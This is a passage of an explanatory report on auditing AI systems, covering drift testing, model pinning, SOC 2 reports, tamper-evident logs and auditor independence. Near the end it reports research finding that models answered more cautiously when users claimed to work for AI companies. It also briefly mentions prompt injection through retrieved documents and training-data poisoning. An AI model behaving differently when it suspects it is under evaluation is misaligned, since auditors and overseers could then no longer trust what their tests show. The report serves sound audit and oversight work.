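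Alternatively, auditors can work at the developer's premises on machines that don't let them copy the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both used in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk to secrets than auditors are, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

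On-site work also helps protect privacy. The bank's auditor can examine payment records on the bank's computers and take away only totals and reference numbers. But a shop that is one of a vendor's thousands of customers probably can't insist on a visit.

### What a customer can test without the vendor

Diakopoulos notes that auditing a system built on another company's model may require access from both companies. The company that built the system can still collect a good deal of evidence on its own.

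A company that uses a vendor's assistant can keep its own accuracy record by having staff grade a random sample of replies each month, and it can rerun a fixed set of test questions on a schedule. As with any generative system, only the fixed set distinguishes a change in the assistant from a change in what customers ask.

Suppose the assistant answers 450 of 500 fixed questions correctly in May and 430 in June. If each month had used a different random set of questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Because the questions are the same, staff can instead count the answers that changed, say 35 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the assistant had not changed, these 50 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

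The shop then has to find out whether the cause lies with the vendor or with its own instructions, documents or settings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends a baseline that lists the model version, prompt templates, data connections, filter settings and logging settings. If none of the items the shop controls changed between May and June, the cause is probably on the vendor's side.

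The shop's logs should contain each input, the reply, the time and the model version. They should also include indirect inputs, such as documents the assistant retrieved, because these may contain injected instructions. The guidelines warn against recording sensitive personal data unless the system needs it, so the shop may have to mask names and card numbers before logging them.

The Cloud Security Alliance says an auditor should confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on the provider's audits, and it recommends an independent assessment of the customer's own use of AI at least once a year. This is because a provider's auditor may find every control in order without knowing that a shop has let its assistant issue refunds of any size. The Alliance's guidelines also suggest simulating poor answers to see whether the customer's monitoring detects them.

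### When the vendor changes the model

Concern about unannounced changes became widespread in 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and the share GPT-4 identified correctly fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

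Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that much of this fall came from the choice of questions. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. The model's behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

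The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. It also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

The March version's 84% looks inconsistent with the claim that it nearly always answered "prime", but the choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. The revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

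The shop could make the same mistake with its own test set. If every question describes a valid refund, an assistant that approves everything gets full marks. The set should include requests the assistant should refuse, some obvious and some difficult. Whether a bad result reflects a lost ability or a changed habit matters less to the shop, because either can break a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

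Vendors now let customers stay on a chosen model version for a time, which is called pinning. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and *Model deprecations*, and in the documentation of OpenAI and Microsoft, which also rents out other developers' models.

| Vendor | What the customer can pin | What can still change | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model ID with fixed parameters | Request routing, safety filters and sampling; some older aliases move to newer versions | 60 days before retirement |
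| OpenAI | A named model | Fixes under the same name; "chat-latest" regularly moves to a newer model | 6 months before retirement, 3 for specialised variants, perhaps 2 weeks for previews |
| Microsoft | A version, if the customer opts out of automatic upgrades | The version, if the customer chose automatic upgrades | 2 weeks before a new default version |

OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. Microsoft's two-week notice period applies to the OpenAI models it hosts, according to its documentation for government customers.

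A pinned model name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A customer whose log recorded the model's name but not the time couldn't tell which replies came from before the fix. Anthropic states that if behaviour changes under a stable model ID, the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure.

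Pinning also delays change without preventing it. If a Microsoft customer opts out of upgrades, the system stops working when the version retires. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on the old and new models before switching. An auditor can ask for the results and check that they predate the switch. The auditor should also find out who receives the vendor's notices, since they may be going to a former employee's address.

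### What must come from the vendor

The shop can't inspect the vendor's training data or scan the model's parameters, so evidence about poisoning has to come from the vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that contracts cover change management, logging, incident reporting and a right to audit or to third-party assessments. Customers should also demand a log of model changes, including changes to data or architecture, with the reasons for them and their risks. Under the guidelines, vendors should support security claims with certificates, audits or outside assessments instead of their word. American bank guidance also covers vendor products but sets no enforceable requirements.

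A large vendor can't give every customer's auditor access, so it usually hires one auditor and shares the report with customers. In the United States, the most common such report is the SOC 2. An independent accountant evaluates a service company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which are set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

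A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, the auditor examined whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had described its system properly and designed suitable controls. A customer who needs to know whether controls worked from January to December needs a Type 2 report for those months.

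A SOC 2 report limited to security should cover who can access the vendor's systems, which is relevant to poisoning by an intruder. It need not cover whether the model's answers have become less accurate or how often prompt injection succeeds. The processing integrity category, which covers complete and accurate processing, is more relevant to drift. The accounting firm Baker Tilly recommends that companies address AI-specific risks in their SOC 2 controls. Schellman, which performs SOC 2 audits, describes a "SOC 2+" report that adds tests of the 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001.

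A 2026 KPMG briefing refers to updated Trust Services Criteria and lists data quality, model reliability and security among the AI risks that SOC reports may need to consider. An auditor should therefore check which edition of the criteria a SOC report used and which AI controls the accountant tested.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers more than security. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard includes controls for data governance and human oversight. But the certificate still concerns the vendor's processes, not a particular model's data.

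The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to check whether the assessment behind either document included the environments where the vendor trains its models. A report that covers only the servers that answer customers' requests provides no evidence about poisoning during training. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as removing the accounts of former staff, and the shop's auditor has to test those controls at the shop.

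### Are the records genuine?

Most of this evidence consists of records kept by the people under audit. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters the log entry for 3 June, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, but could not change a daily hash that an outside party already holds. The insider therefore has at most a day to rewrite an entry undetected.

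Wang goes further and has the blockchain software enforce the approval process, so that no payment can proceed until the system has recorded the model's score. This addresses a weakness of protected logs, which is that an insider can avoid creating an alert at all by approving a payment without having the model score it. An outside auditor can also hold a full copy of the record. Wang tested the prototype on about 8,000 simulated transactions, not in a working company.

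No log of this kind can prove that its entries were true or complete when somebody wrote them. To test completeness, an auditor can compare the log with a record that the same people don't control. At the bank, the number of scored payments should match the number in the payment ledger. At the shop, the auditor can use the vendor's figures. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage by model and access key. If the export shows 8% more usage in June than the shop's log accounts for, some requests are missing from the log or somebody is using the shop's key for another purpose. The export can also confirm which models the shop used.

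Missing logs may be more common than forged ones. In the GitHub projects examined by Foalem and colleagues, 89.3% of the 5,733 calls to responsible-AI software libraries concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness, and developers seldom logged the resulting measurements. Their survey of practitioners is weak evidence about the industry because only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited. An auditor should ask to see sample log entries before the audited period begins, while the company can still add what is missing.

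### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several doubts about the plan, most of which apply to ordinary audits too.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko. This is compatible with the PCAOB's view that inquiry is the weakest kind of evidence, because an engineer can tell the auditor within minutes which log matters, and the auditor can then test the log.

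Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. For the bank's fraud model, that would mean people who understand data pipelines, statistics, security testing and payment fraud. Few internal audit departments are likely to have them all. A department can hire specialists, but somebody on the team must understand the work well enough to challenge it.

Auditors also have to consider that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks but changed who the user claimed to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user claimed to work for an AI company. An auditor of the shop's assistant should therefore use ordinary customer accounts and ordinary-looking messages. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's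 behaviour outside tests, while Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't reveal problems before they happen. The shop's auditor can review real conversations for existing failures and use planted messages to look for new ones.

Close contact with staff makes an auditor better informed but possibly less critical. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedded auditing "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce that risk by rotating auditors and having the board, not the team that runs the model, appoint them.

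Independence also depends on what the auditor may publish. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from a report, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks even this allows too much redaction, and Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Some redaction is hard to avoid because a report that explains a working attack could help criminals repeat it. The auditor can at least insist on marking each deletion with its reason and on giving the full text to a regulator or to the customer's own auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
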